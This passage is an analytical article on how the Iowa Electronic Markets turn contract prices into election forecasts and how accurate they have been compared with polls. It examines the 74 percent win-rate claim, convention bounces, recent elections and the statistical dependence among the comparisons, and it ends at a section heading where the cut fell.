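# How accurate the Iowa Electronic Markets have been at forecasting elections, compared with polls

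## How a market price becomes a vote forecast

The Iowa Electronic Markets (IEM) are a small exchange at the University of Iowa where people use their own money to trade contracts whose payoffs depend on election results. The prices serve as forecasts of the vote. In several papers, Joyce Berg, Robert Forsythe, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz reported that these prices were usually closer to the result than opinion polls were. *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) gives the best-known figure, that the market was closer than the poll in 74 percent of 964 comparisons.

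The four were assessing their own market. Forsythe and Nelson founded it with George Neumann, another Iowa economist, and Berg, Nelson and Rietz were directors of it when they published the 74 percent figure. Their involvement is a reason to examine the choices behind the figure closely, though it does not make the figure wrong. The political scientists Erikson and Wlezien (2008), for example, objected that the Iowa group took polls as reported instead of first turning them into forecasts.

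The idea for the market dates from the spring of 1988, when Jesse Jackson won Michigan's Democratic presidential primary, a result the polls had not predicted. In a University of Iowa account (2016), Nelson recalled that the founders wondered how so many people had missed it and whether another mechanism might do better. Trading opened that June, and the IEM has run markets on every presidential election since. In *Forecasting 2026 Congressional Control*, Gruca and Rietz (2026) used it to forecast that year's midterms.

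### Contracts, portfolios and trades

The accuracy studies use the vote-share contract, which pays $1 times a candidate's share of the vote. Under the rules in the Iowa Electronic Markets' *IEM Prospectus 1996 Presidential Election Vote-Share Market*, a contract would pay 32.4 cents if its candidate took 32.4 percent of the combined Democratic and Republican vote. In 1988 the multiplier was $2.50, so the forecast was the price divided by 2.5. The exchange also lists winner-take-all contracts, which pay $1 if a stated outcome happens and nothing otherwise.

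The exchange does not set prices or bet against anyone. It issues contracts only in complete sets, called unit portfolios, which contain one of each contract in the market and cost $1. In a two-candidate vote-share market, the two shares must add up to 100 percent, so the two payoffs add up to $1. The exchange therefore pays out exactly what it took in, whoever wins. It also buys portfolios back for $1 at any time. According to the Iowa Electronic Markets' *Objects Traded in the IEM*, contracts enter and leave circulation only through these sales and buybacks.

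After that, traders deal with each other. Someone who has bought a portfolio can hold it to the end and get the dollar back, or split it and sell the half that looks overpriced. To sell, the trader posts an ask (an offer to sell at a stated price) or accepts another trader's bid (an offer to buy). A computer queues the bids and asks by price, with the oldest first when prices are equal, and records a trade when a bid and an ask meet. Everyone can see the best bid, the best ask and the last trade price, but the number of contracts waiting behind the best offers is hidden.

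Berg and Rietz, in *Market Design, Manipulation, and Accuracy in Political Prediction Markets*, give the example of a trader in 2012 who believes that Barack Obama will take 51.2 percent of the two-party vote and sees the Obama contract priced at 48 cents. Buying the contract and holding it through the election brings an expected profit of 3.2 cents, and the purchase pushes the price up toward the trader's estimate. A trader who thinks 48 cents is too high but owns no Obama contracts can buy a portfolio of one Obama and one Romney contract for $1, sell the Obama contract for 48 cents, and keep the Romney contract at a net cost of 52 cents.

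Portfolios also keep the prices consistent with one another. Suppose the best bids are 53 cents for the Democrat and 48 cents for the Republican. Another trader can buy a portfolio from the exchange for $1, sell its two contracts for $1.01 and make a cent without risk. Berg and Rietz report that traders take these opportunities when they appear. This trading keeps the sum of the prices close to $1, but prices of 70 and 30 cents meet that condition as well as prices of 52 and 48, so something else has to bring each price to the right level.

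### Why the price should equal the expected share

The profit motive of the trader in the Obama example partly explains why an IEM price can serve as a vote forecast. The rest of the explanation concerns risk. Most market prices are not direct forecasts, because investors dislike risk. A company's stock, for example, generally trades below what investors expect it to be worth later, and the discount compensates them for bearing the risk. If IEM prices included a similar discount, a price of 50 cents might mean an expected vote share of 53 percent, and nobody would know what correction to apply.

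Berg and colleagues argue that there is no such discount. In standard asset-pricing theory, investors earn a premium only for risk that they cannot shed by holding a little of everything. Stockholders face plenty of it, since a recession drags down nearly all companies at once. On the IEM, a little of everything is the unit portfolio, and it pays $1 whatever the voters do. Each cent that the Democratic contract loses, the Republican contract gains. In symbols:

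P(t) = E[P(t+h)] / (1 + k)^h

Here P(t) is today's price, E[P(t+h)] is the price traders expect after time h, and k is the return they demand for waiting. That return is the riskless interest rate plus a premium for risk that diversification cannot remove. The interest rate is zero because cash in an IEM account earns no interest, and the unit portfolio makes the risk premium zero. With k = 0, today's price equals the expected later price, and on the last day the price is the payoff, which is the vote share.

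The argument has two weaknesses. The interest rate is zero only inside the exchange, and a trader who deposits money in February could have earned a return on it elsewhere by November. People might also buy contracts as insurance. *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* (Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues, 1992) gives the hypothetical example of arms makers buying shares in a pacifist candidate to offset the business they would lose if the pacifist won. Such buyers would pay more than the expected vote share. But IEM traders can invest at most $500 each, which is too little to insure against much, and Berg and colleagues conclude that hedging does not significantly affect the market's prices.

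The same reasoning gives a winner-take-all price a different meaning. If a candidate wins with probability q, the contract is worth q × $1 + (1 − q) × $0, which is q dollars, so a price of 60 cents implies a 60 percent chance of winning. The two kinds of price can differ widely on the same day. Gruca and Rietz (2024) reported in *Iowa Electronic Markets* that on September 29, 2024, the Democratic vote-share contract stood at 54.5 cents and the Democratic winner-take-all contract at 85.7. These prices are consistent because a candidate with an expected nine-point lead is very likely to finish first. In the last days of the 2004 campaign, Gaynor (2004) reported in *Online exchanges let political junkies bet on candidates they think will win* that George W. Bush stood at 61 cents and John Kerry at 39 in the winner-take-all market. The vote-share market had them nearly tied, so reading the 61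 cents as a vote share would have wrongly suggested a landslide.

The IEM's winner-take-all contracts pay out based on the popular vote. In 2016, traders collected $1 for each Democratic contract they held, even though Donald Trump became president.

Accuracy studies mostly use the vote-share contracts because a forecast of, say, 54.5 percent can be compared directly with the vote count. A winner-take-all price is harder to check. Trump won the popular vote in 2024, but that one outcome cannot show whether his chance in September was 14 percent or 45. Winner-take-all prices may also be unreliable long before an election. In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) examined a large set of prediction-market trades and found that, when the event was far off, prices were too low for likely outcomes and too high for unlikely ones.

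The founders, Forsythe and colleagues, started with vote shares for a more practical reason. They feared that in a lopsided race, the prices of all-or-nothing contracts would settle near the maximum and zero, and traders would lose interest.

### What pollsters ask and what traders are paid for

A pollster asks a representative sample of likely voters whom they would choose if the election were held today. The poll's accuracy depends on a good sample and truthful answers, and its margin of error is calculated from sampling theory. IEM traders earn money by answering a different question, which Berg, Forsythe and colleagues phrase in *Results from a Dozen Years of Election Futures Markets Research* as "Who will everyone vote for on election day?" How traders themselves would vote doesn't matter, and they don't have to be eligible to vote.

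Until about 1940, pollsters asked people how they would vote in the coming election. They then switched to asking how people would vote if the election were held today, believing that people would answer more readily. According to research that Berg, Nelson and Rietz cite, the wording changes how many people call themselves undecided but not the split between Democrats and Republicans. The larger difference between polls and the market is in what each person contributes. A poll respondent reports one vote, and every respondent counts about equally. A trader judges how the whole electorate will vote, can allow for a surge after a party convention that will probably fade, and has more influence on the price the more money he or she commits. Traders also read the polls, so the market price in June very likely incorporates information from the polls, which don't incorporate the price.

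### Who the traders are, and how few

The IEM's traders have not been a representative sample of voters. In 1988, the founders admitted only members of the university community, because the university's lawyers worried about gambling and securities law. Students were the largest group. Of the traders who answered a survey that September, 71 percent were men and more than 90 percent were white. Among the likely voters, 46 percent were Republicans, compared with 31 percent in a national poll taken the same week. Later markets admitted traders from around the world but were not much more representative. In 2000, 75 percent of active traders were men, and 20 percent lived in Iowa, a state with 1 percent of the country's population.

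Forsythe and colleagues found that traders tended to let their political preferences bias their judgment, which would be a serious defect if the price were an average of opinions. They explain the market's success in 1988 by arguing that prices depend on "marginal traders", a smaller group who regularly bought and sold close to the going price and showed much less of this bias. When other traders overpay for a candidate they like, someone in that group profits.

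The group can be very small, however. Berg, Nelson and Rietz give these totals for the presidential vote-share markets:

| Election | Active traders | Contracts traded | Dollars traded | Dollars traded in the last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 155 | 15,826 | $8,123 | $1,924 |
| 1992 | 592 | 78,007 | $21,445 | $569 |
| 1996 | 264 | 23,093 | $3,628 | $312 |
| 2000 | 790 | 46,820 | $13,694 | $609 |
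| 2004 | 777 | 339,222 | $46,237 | $2,476 |

In the last week of the 1996 campaign, the forecast came from 41 people who traded a total of $312. The market has not grown steadily since. Berg and Rietz counted 197 active vote-share traders in 2012, when nearly 127 million people voted for the two main candidates.

Thin trading can distort the forecast, which is usually the price of the last trade before midnight. If nobody trades that day, the previous day's price carries over. In late August 2024, one trader bid up to 10 cents above the going price for a large number of Democratic contracts. Other traders quickly sold to that trader, and the bids and asks recovered, but Gruca and Rietz note that the distorted last-trade prices stayed on the record for some time.

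### Putting prices and polls on one scale

Vote-share prices and poll numbers can't be compared directly. Polls include undecided voters and supporters of minor candidates. The Democratic and Republican prices often add up to a cent or two more or less than $1, because the last trade in each contract happened at a different moment. In mid-September 2016, for example, Hillary Clinton's contract stood at 57 cents and Trump's at 45, for a total of $1.02. The contracts have also varied between elections; the 2000 market, for instance, paid on shares of a three-party vote that included the Reform Party.

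Berg, Nelson and Rietz deal with all of this by converting everything to the two-party vote share, meaning each candidate's share of the combined Democratic and Republican total. With D and R as the two prices, or the two poll percentages, the forecast margin is:

margin = (D − R) / (D + R)

They compute the actual margin from the vote count in the same way. The absolute error is then half the distance between the two margins, whichever way the forecast missed:

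error = |forecast margin − actual margin| / 2

Halving the error in the margin gives the error in each candidate's share, in percentage points, because each point that moves from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two.

Suppose the Democratic contract last trades at $0.52 and the Republican at $0.47. A poll that day has the Democrat ahead 50 to 42, with 8 percent undecided, and the Democrat then wins 51 to 49.

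- **Market:** The prices sum to $0.99. The forecast margin is 0.05 / 0.99, or 5.05 points. The actual margin is 2 points, so the error is 3.05 / 2, about 1.5 points.
- **Poll:** The two candidates sum to 92 percent. The forecast margin is 8 / 92, or 8.70 points, and the error is 6.70 / 2, about 3.3 points.

The market beats the poll in this comparison, partly because of how undecided voters are treated. Dividing by 92 assigns the undecided 8 percent to the candidates in the same 50-to-42 proportion as decided voters, which widens the Democrat's lead from 8 points to 8.7. If six of those eight points had gone to the trailing Republican instead, the poll forecast would have been 52 to 48 and its error 1.0, smaller than the market's. Nobody knows before the election how undecided voters will split, and poll researchers conventionally allocate them proportionally.

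## Accuracy on the eve of elections

The simplest time to check a vote-share price is the night before the election, when little can still change the result. Berg and colleagues did this for the IEM's first dozen years, in a study they circulated as a draft in 2003 and published in 2008. They took the last price before midnight for 237 contracts in 49 markets. The markets covered 41 elections in 13 countries, ranging from American presidential races to a Turkish parliamentary election and Sweden's 1994 vote on joining the European Union. The forecasts showed no obvious tendency to run high or low. The largest errors were in the 1992 Democratic primaries in Illinois and Michigan, where traders misjudged how Paul Tsongas and Jerry Brown would do.

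Erikson and Wlezien (2012) noted that people who believe markets forecast better than polls most often cite Iowa's vote-share markets, and that the belief had spread from economics into other disciplines and popular books. The election-eve evidence for it is fairly modest. Berg and colleagues had polls from the final week for 15 national elections, and they found these average errors:

| Forecast | Average error (points) |
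|---|---|
| Polls from the last week | 1.91 |
| IEM price at midnight on election eve | 1.49 |
| IEM average price over the last week | 1.58 |

They reported a last-week price as well as the midnight price because the midnight price contains the latest information but can jump around, since few bids and asks remain on the last day. The last-week price gives more weight to prices at which more contracts changed hands, and it covers roughly the same days as the polls.

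By either measure, the market was closer than the polls in only 9 of the 15 elections. If the two methods were equally good, the market would be closer in nine or more about 30 percent of the time. A few races account for much of the difference in average error, notably the American elections of 1988 and 1992, in which the market did far better. In most of the others, it did about as well as the average poll.

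The poll figure of 1.91 points is also the error of a typical single poll, because Berg and colleagues calculated each poll's error and then averaged the errors, rather than averaging the polls first. If one poll has the Democrat two points too high and another two points too low, each is wrong by two points, but their average is exactly right. Someone who averaged the final polls would therefore usually have done better than 1.91 points, though the 15-election comparison does not show by how much.

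### Which elections the market forecast well

In their 2008 paper on long-run accuracy, Berg and colleagues extended the election-eve record through 2004 and divided it by type of election:

| Elections | Markets | Contracts | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential | 6 | 14 | 1.33 |
| Other US | 14 | 50 | 3.43 |
| Outside the US | 30 | 175 | 2.12 |

The presidential markets, which made the IEM famous, were clearly its most accurate. Their typical error was about 3 percent of the typical share. The error in the foreign markets was only 2.12 points, but that was about 12 percent of the average party's share, which was about 17 percent because each market had about six contracts.

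Berg, Forsythe and Rietz had earlier studied why some American markets were more accurate than others and, according to Berg and colleagues, found that three factors explained most of the variation. Markets were more accurate when they covered presidential rather than congressional, state or local races, when trading was heavier near the election, and when they had fewer contracts. These conditions tend to occur together, because a presidential race usually has two main candidates and attracts more traders than a race for governor. It also produces far more polls for those traders to read, so it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy comes from the market's design and how much from the quality of public information about presidential races.

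### How biased traders can produce accurate prices

The Iowa group credits the IEM's accuracy in general, not only in 1988, to its less partisan marginal traders. According to Berg and colleagues, Oliven and Rietz later found a similar pattern in trading mistakes. Typical traders often accepted a worse price than the best one available, for example by buying a contract directly when it was cheaper to buy a portfolio and sell the other half. This mistake leaves a trader with less money whoever wins the election. The traders who posted the best bids and asks made such mistakes much less often.

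The difference matters because of how the exchange records prices. Suppose the best offer for the Democratic contract is 100 contracts at 52 cents, and a partisan who expects the Democrat to take 60 percent of the vote buys 20 of them. The partisan pays 52 cents each, and the recorded price stays at 52. The partisan's optimism doesn't affect the forecast, because the person who posted the offer set the price. An optimist can move the price only by buying all the contracts offered at 52 cents and paying more for the next ones.

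In this way, a crowd of biased people can produce a good forecast, but only if the careful traders have enough money and contracts to meet whatever orders arrive and do not all share the same error. The first condition seems to have failed in 1996, and the second may have failed in 2016.

### The late price move of 1996

In the 1996 race between Bill Clinton and Bob Dole, the market was close to the eventual result for most of the year, but the price moved away from it in the last few days. By midnight on election eve, the forecast was further from the result than at any time since the Super Tuesday primaries in March. This was the IEM's worst presidential performance relative to the final polls in the dozen-year study.

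According to Berg and colleagues, the move apparently came from new traders who brought in a large amount of cash late in the campaign. The episode is consistent with the finding that heavier late trading goes with better forecasts, because traders exchanged only 592 contracts in the last week, the fewest in any of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. In a market that small, a few determined newcomers can buy everything the regular traders are offering, and other traders have little time to push the price back before the market closes.

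Berg and colleagues argue that the market was still much more accurate and stable than the polls over most of the 1996 campaign, and that forecasts over a full campaign are more interesting than election-eve forecasts. That may be true, but the election-eve figures were meant to support a different claim.

### Presidential elections since 2004

The market's final vote-share forecast in 2008 was off by just 0.2 percentage points. It gave Barack Obama 53.5 percent and John McCain 46.5, according to a press release reprinted in *Iowa prediction market* (Farrell, 2008), and Obama took 53.7 percent of the two-party vote. Traders had exchanged only $8,342 worth of vote-share contracts by then.

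For 2012, PBS reported a final IEM forecast of 50.9 percent for Obama and 48.7 for Mitt Romney, or 51.1 percent for Obama when the two are scaled to add up to 100. PBS compared it with an early count of 50 to 48.4 and judged it "not too shabby". The market's error was about 0.3 points against that count, but it grew to 0.8 as officials counted more ballots and Obama's share of the two-party vote rose to 51.9 percent. Kiplinger's *Gamblers Are Surprisingly Accurate at Picking the Next President* reported that the final national polls had the race essentially tied. An exact tie would have missed by 1.9 points.

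Final prices for later elections are harder to find, although the IEM ran vote-share markets in 2016, 2020 and 2024. The IEM's own record, *Previous Market Performance*, lists no named race after 2008. The prices below for those three elections are from earlier in each campaign, not election eve. All figures are the Democrat's percentage of the two-party vote.

| Election | Date of forecast | IEM | National polls | Result |
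|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Election eve | 53.5 | Not found | 53.7 |
| 2012 | Election eve | 51.1 | About 50 | 51.9 |
| 2016 | During the campaign | 53.5 | 51 or less | 51.1 |
| 2020 | August 26 | 50.1 | Not found | 52.3 |
| 2024 | September 29 | 54.5 | 51.6 | 49.2 |

The market's election-eve errors in 2016 and 2020 can be estimated from the Iowa group's running averages. Berg and Rietz put the average presidential error at 1.13 points through 2012, and Gruca and Rietz put it at 1.34 points through 2020. The later average covers 22 contracts, and the four from 2016 and 2020 must have had an average error of about 2.3 points to raise it that much. The same calculation gives about 0.4 points for 2008 and 2012 together, close to the 0.5 implied by the reported prices, so the estimate is probably not far off. By this estimate, the market's final forecasts in 2016 and 2020 were, on average,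 less accurate than the typical final poll in the dozen-years study.

More is known about the IEM's accuracy over the 2016 campaign as a whole than on election eve. *Assessing the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election Popular Vote Forecasts* (Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) compared six forecasting methods over the last 100 days. Even with its prices averaged over a week to smooth them, the IEM missed Hillary Clinton's share by 4.8 points on average, the largest error of the six. A combination of several published poll averages missed by 1.6. Over the previous six elections the order had been reversed, with average errors of 1.3 points for the IEM and 2.8 for polls. *The 2020 (Re)Election According to the Iowa Electronic Market*, by the Iowa researchers Gruca and Rietz (2020), also shows the IEM becoming less accurate, with average errors over the last 100 days of 1.10 points in 2008, 2.03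 in 2012 and 5.16 in 2016.

Graefe and colleagues speculate that dislike of Donald Trump led IEM traders to overestimate Clinton's share. The traders tend to be well educated and fairly well off, and many people like them disliked Trump. If the traders who set the prices shared that dislike and let it affect their judgment, there would have been few traders on the other side to profit from the mistake. Experts, citizens and polls also overestimated Clinton's share, though by less. The experts might have been influenced by her steady lead in the polls and by Trump's bad press.

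In August 2020 the IEM's two markets gave conflicting forecasts. Gruca and Rietz report that on August 26 the vote-share market had the race almost exactly even, while the winner-take-all market gave Trump only a 31 percent chance of winning the popular vote. A forecast of an even vote would normally imply a chance of about 50 percent. Joe Biden won the popular vote by more than four points, so the winner-take-all market was the more accurate of the two.

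In 2024 the vote-share market was wrong about who would finish first. On September 29, Gruca and Rietz recorded its forecast of 54.5 percent for the Democrats. A day later, the New York Times polling average had Kamala Harris ahead by 49 to 46. Harris ended with about 49.2 percent of the two-party vote. By that measure, the market missed by 5.3 points and the polling average by 2.3. Opinion could still change in the remaining five weeks, so part of each error may reflect real movement among voters, but that movement would have affected the market and the polls alike. The market was also tiny, with less than $2,000 worth of contracts traded in the 16 months since it opened.

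Like the IEM, other prediction markets misjudged that election. According to Axios (2024), they never gave Trump more than a 43 percent chance of winning the popular vote before Election Day, and in mid-August they put his chance below 20 percent.

### Control of Congress in 2026

For the 2026 midterm elections, Gruca and Rietz compared the IEM's prices with those of Kalshi, a much larger commercial exchange. Both exchanges sold winner-take-all contracts on which party would control the House and the Senate. Prices on both made a Democratic House the most likely result, but they differed on the Senate. Each exchange also ran a market on the combined result for the two chambers, where the favorite changed during the campaign from a split Congress to Democratic control of both.

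Republicans can be favored to control the Senate even when the most likely combination is Democratic control of both chambers. Suppose traders see a 45 percent chance of a fully Democratic Congress, a 40 percent chance of a Democratic House with a Republican Senate, and a 15 percent chance of a fully Republican Congress. Republicans would then have a 55 percent chance of controlling the Senate, because they control it in both of the last two combinations.

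The IEM's prices were sometimes only rough estimates of probability. The January 31 quotes in the Iowa Electronic Markets' *Market Information* (2026) list a last trade of 73.5 cents for the contract on a Democratic House and a Republican Senate, but the best bid was only 51 cents. The last prices of the market's five contracts also added up to $1.41, although exactly one of them would pay $1. Scaling the prices to add up to $1 lowers the implied chance of that outcome from 73.5 percent to 52 percent.

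Gruca and Rietz also studied how prices moved from day to day. Neither the IEM nor Kalshi consistently led the other. Past changes in IEM prices did not help to predict the next ones, which is what economists expect of a market that absorbs news quickly. Kalshi's prices sometimes showed momentum, meaning that a rise tended to follow a rise. Gruca and Rietz suggest that Kalshi's size attracts large hedgers and speculators, whom the IEM's investment limit seems to keep away. These findings don't measure accuracy, because a price can move unpredictably from day to day and still be several points wrong.

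The Senate result could not show whether Kalshi or the IEM had forecast better, whichever party won. Kalshi at one point gave the Democrats a 51 percent chance of winning the Senate. Suppose the IEM gave them 45 percent on the same day. A Democratic victory would favor Kalshi only slightly, because it is just 1.13 times as likely under a 51 percent forecast as under a 45 percent one. Winner-take-all forecasts have to be judged over many contests, by how often events with similar prices happen. By conventional statistical standards, it takes about 140 independent contests to distinguish a market whose 70 percent favorites win 70 percent of the time from one whose 70 percent favorites win only 60 percent of the time, and congressional elections are held every two years.

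## Market prices against 964 polls, 1988 to 2004

In their 2008 paper, Berg and colleagues compared prices with polls not just on election eve but from the opening of each vote-share market. They took every national poll they could find from five presidential campaigns and checked whether the poll or the IEM price at the time was closer to the final two-party vote. The price was closer for 709 of the 964 polls, or 74 percent.

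### Choosing the polls and matching them to prices

The polls for 1988, 1992 and 1996 came from news reports, and those for 2000 and 2004 from PollingReport.com. One poll often contains several results. Berg and colleagues preferred results for likely voters, then registered voters, then all adults. They used the answers to the longer list of candidates if a pollster asked about both a long list and a short one. They dropped polls with imprecise dates and polls conducted before the market opened.

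Consecutive reports from a tracking poll can include many of the same respondents, so Berg and colleagues counted only reports whose samples didn't overlap. For example, if a pollster interviews 300 new people each day and reports the last three days together, Tuesday's report shares 600 of its 900 respondents with Monday's. For a poll like this, Berg and colleagues kept every third report, working backward from the last one before the election. The final sample had 59 polls from 1988, 151 from 1992, 157 from 1996, 229 from 2000 and 368 from 2004.

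Berg and colleagues compared each poll with the last IEM price before midnight on the poll's final day of interviewing. Pollsters usually publish a day or so later, so traders had seen earlier polls but not that one. The researchers converted both forecasts to two-party shares and counted the one with the smaller absolute error as the winner, with exact ties counted as wins for the poll. When several polls ended on the same day, they compared each with the same price.

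Some of these choices favored the polls. Likely-voter polls tend to be more accurate than others, and the tie rule could only help the polls. Leaving out Ross Perot, the independent candidate in 1992, removed one of the market's best forecasts, which missed his vote share by 0.3 points on election eve.

The most disputed choice was to use raw polls, but Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, accept the Iowa group's result for raw polls and reproduce it with their own data. They compared each day's price with the latest poll that had ended at least two days earlier, which gave traders time to see it. Over the last 200 days of the same five campaigns, the price was closer to the election result 75 percent of the time. The 74 percent figure therefore does not depend on traders not having seen the newest poll.

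### Wins and errors at different horizons

Berg and colleagues divided the 964 comparisons by the number of days left before the election:

| Days before election | Polls | Market wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 360 | 268 | 74% |
| 66–100 | 131 | 110 | 84% |
| 32–65 | 173 | 117 | 68% |
| 6–31 | 222 | 161 | 73% |
| Last 5 | 78 | 53 | 68% |
| Whole campaign | 964 | 709 | 74% |

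They suggested that, if anything, the market's accuracy relative to polls improves further from the election. The win rates give this little support, since they go up and down, and the 74 percent for polls more than 100 days out is barely above the 73 percent for all later polls combined.

A win rate, however, counts a win of a tenth of a point the same as a win of five points. Berg and colleagues also reported average errors for the whole campaign, for polls more than 100 days before the election, and for the last five days. The figures below for 6 to 100 days are calculated from those averages and the number of polls in each period.

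| Days before election | IEM error (points) | Poll error (points) | Gap (points) | IEM error as share of poll error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 2.65 | 4.49 | 1.84 | 59% |
| 6–100 | 1.36 | 2.86 | 1.50 | 47% |
| Last 5 | 1.11 | 1.62 | 0.51 | 69% |
| Whole campaign | 1.82 | 3.37 | 1.55 | 54% |

The market's advantage in points grows with the horizon, from about half a point in the last five days to almost two points beyond 100 days. This is partly because all early forecasts miss by more, which allows a larger gap. In proportion to the polls' error, the market did best between 6 and 100 days out. Berg and colleagues say the market beat the polls about 75 percent of the time, both on election eve and several months earlier, and that description fits the data better than a steady improvement at longer horizons.

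### Convention bounces

The market's win rate against the polls was highest, at 84 percent, 66 to 100 days before the election, when seven of the ten party conventions took place. Candidates usually get a "convention bounce", a rise in the polls after their convention, and often fall back later. Gallup's *The “Bounce” Game* measures the bounce as the change in a candidate's support from the last national poll before the convention to the first one after it. The average bounce from 1964 through 2000 was about 6 points.

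A temporary bounce can badly distort a forecast made from a raw poll. Suppose a race that will end in a tie stands at 46 to 46 in July, with 8 percent undecided. After the first convention, one candidate gains six points, half from the opponent and half from the undecided, and leads 52 to 43. That is 54.7 percent of the two-party vote, 4.7 points above the final result. Traders who remember earlier bounces have good reason not to pay 54.7 cents for the candidate's contract.

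Some of the bounce in the polls after a convention may not come from voters changing their minds. Gelman and Rothschild (2016) argue in *Don't believe the bounce* that swings in the polls come from changes in who answers surveys. After the 2016 Republican convention, Donald Trump's supporters were excited and more willing to respond, and the same was true of Hillary Clinton's supporters after the Democratic convention.

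Berg and colleagues saw no such strong bounces in IEM prices, and linked this to the market's success 66 to 100 days before the election. If they are right, the market should have beaten the polls most often in the years with the largest bounces. The table compares the market's record in that period with Gallup's measurements of the bounces. The 2004 figures come from Gallup's *Conventions Typically Result in Five-Point Bounce* (2008).

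| Election | Democratic bounce | Republican bounce | Market wins, 66–100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 7 | 6 | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| 1992 | 16 | 5 | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| 1996 | 5 | 3 | 30 of 33 (91%) |
| 2000 | 8 | 4 | 37 of 39 (95%) |
| 2004 | −1 | 2 | 25 of 28 (89%) |

The results were nearly the reverse of the prediction. The market had one of its weaker records in 1992, after the largest bounce Gallup had ever measured. In 2004, when there was almost no bounce, it beat the polls in 25 of 28 comparisons. Only the Democratic convention fell within the period that year, and John Kerry's support dropped by a point after it.

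One likely reason is that some bounces last. According to Gallup, the conventions of 1988 and 1992 were turning points that put the trailing candidate ahead for the rest of the campaign. Bill Clinton rose 16 points in 1992, helped by Perot's withdrawal from the race. *Accuracy and Forecast Standard Error of Prediction Markets*, an earlier working paper by Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2003), shows that IEM traders still had George H. W. Bush ahead by 1.2 points in August 1992, 84 days before the election. Clinton won by 6.9 points.

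The 2000 campaign fits the bounce explanation much better. The conventions temporarily changed which candidate led the polls, and the market was more accurate than the polls in all but two of the comparisons. Bounces probably contributed to the market's advantage that year, but they can't explain its 2004 record.

### The market's worst campaign

In 1988 the market was closer than the poll to the election outcome in 34 of 59 comparisons, or 58 percent. If the market and the polls had been equally likely to be closer each time, the market would have done at least that well about 15 percent of the time, so the result is not statistically significant.

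The market started that campaign well and won 13 of the 14 comparisons more than 100 days out. Michael Dukakis led Bush by 17 points in one poll from the convention season, and Erikson and Wlezien credit the market with correctly ignoring this "bubble". But prices then stayed close to even for too long. The 2003 working paper by Berg and colleagues has these forecasts, compared with Bush's final margin of 7.9 points:

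| Days before election | Forecast margin |
|---|---|
| 84 | Dukakis by 0.2 |
| 56 | Bush by 1.2 |
| 28 | Bush by 2.1 |
| 14 | Bush by 6.1 |
| 1 | Bush by 7.7 |

Between 65 and 32 days before the election, roughly September and the first week of October, the market beat the polls in one of 13 comparisons. Erikson and Wlezien write that the market generally reflected Bush's lead once it was clear in the polls. That is generous, because prices didn't reflect the size of the lead until mid-October. Prices moved amid heavy trading around the second presidential debate, and from October 14 onward the market's forecast was never off by more than 1.5 points.

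Traders may have been slow to believe Bush's autumn lead because of the same caution that helped them discount Dukakis's lead in the summer. The small number of traders is another possible explanation, but the 1996 market was also small and had the best record of the five, beating the polls in 87 percent of comparisons.

### Poll averages, daily comparisons and likely voters

The main comparison matches each market price against a single poll, although the price can reflect every poll published so far. Berg and colleagues therefore repeated it with a moving average of the latest five polls. Overall, the market was still closer to the election result 71 percent of the time, down from 74 percent.

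Averaging polls does not remove an error they all share. In 1996, most polls overstated Clinton's lead, and averaging mainly removed the occasional poll that had landed near the result by luck. The market's win rate that year was 87 percent against individual polls and 94 percent against averaged polls.

In 2004, averaging helped the polls a great deal. During the last 31 days, the market beat single polls in 64 of 97 comparisons but beat the average of the five newest polls in only 40. About three polls came out each day that month, so a five-poll average was less noisy and still very recent, whereas in 1988 five polls typically covered almost two weeks.

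Berg and colleagues also compared the market's closing price each day with the most recent poll, or with the average if several came out that day. This comparison includes days without a new poll, and the market was more accurate on 75 percent of 1,464 days. It again did poorly late in the 2004 campaign, when it was more accurate on only 14 of the last 31 days. Finally, they used only polls of likely voters, which reduced the sample to 536 polls. The market's overall win rate fell by no more than 2 percent in any period.

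### Why 964 polls are not 964 pieces of evidence

Berg and colleagues tested the market's win rates with a binomial test, which treats each comparison as a separate coin toss. With 964 fair tosses, the expected number of market wins is 482 and the standard deviation is about 15.5. The market won 709 comparisons, more than 14 standard deviations above the expected number, and Berg and colleagues report a p-value of 0.000.

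Comparisons within a campaign are not independent, however. All the forecasts for 1996 are judged against the same election result, so if voters move late in a campaign, most of the earlier forecasts miss in the same direction. Polls also share errors even when opinion is stable. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues studied 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level elections. They estimated that polls of the same election shared an error averaging about 2 points, perhaps because pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups and use similar methods to guess who will vote.

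The market's errors are even more closely linked, because each day's price usually starts from the previous day's. In a 2003 working paper, Berg and colleagues regressed each day's forecast margin on the previous day's over the last 100 days of four campaigns. The coefficients ranged from 0.93 to 0.99, so a market that was three points wrong one day was probably about three points wrong the next.

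The daily comparison shows how misleading it can be to treat each result as an independent coin toss. In 1988, more than 100 days before the election, the market beat 13 of 14 polls, and in the daily comparison it won on all 52 days. If each day were an independent toss, the probability of 52 straight wins would be about one in 4.5 quadrillion. But all 52 days fell in one summer, and the wins reflected a single correct judgment by traders that Dukakis's lead would not last.

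A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much information is lost. If N comparisons fall into groups of m, and any two outcomes in the same group have correlation r, they are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent comparisons. The average here is 193 polls per election. Nobody has reported the value of r for these data, but even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce the 964 comparisons to about 48. The market's 74 percent would still be significant with that many. With a correlation of 0.5, there would be only about 10, and it would not be.

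The most cautious method is to count each election once. The market won more than half of its comparisons in all five elections. If each election were a coin toss, the chance of five wins would be 1/32, or about 0.03. That is just below the conventional 0.05 threshold, but it is also the smallest p-value that five elections can produce. This method counts 1988, when the market won 58 percent of its comparisons, as a full win. If 1988 had gone the other way, the p-value would have been 6/32, or 0.19. Erikson and Wlezien warn that their own tests of the market also rest on many observations from only five elections.

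In Erikson and Wlezien's data for the last 200 days, the market's average error was smaller than the raw polls' in all five elections. The evidence that IEM prices beat raw polls from 1988 to 2004 is therefore good, but far weaker than a p-value of 0.000 implies.

### How much 2004 counts

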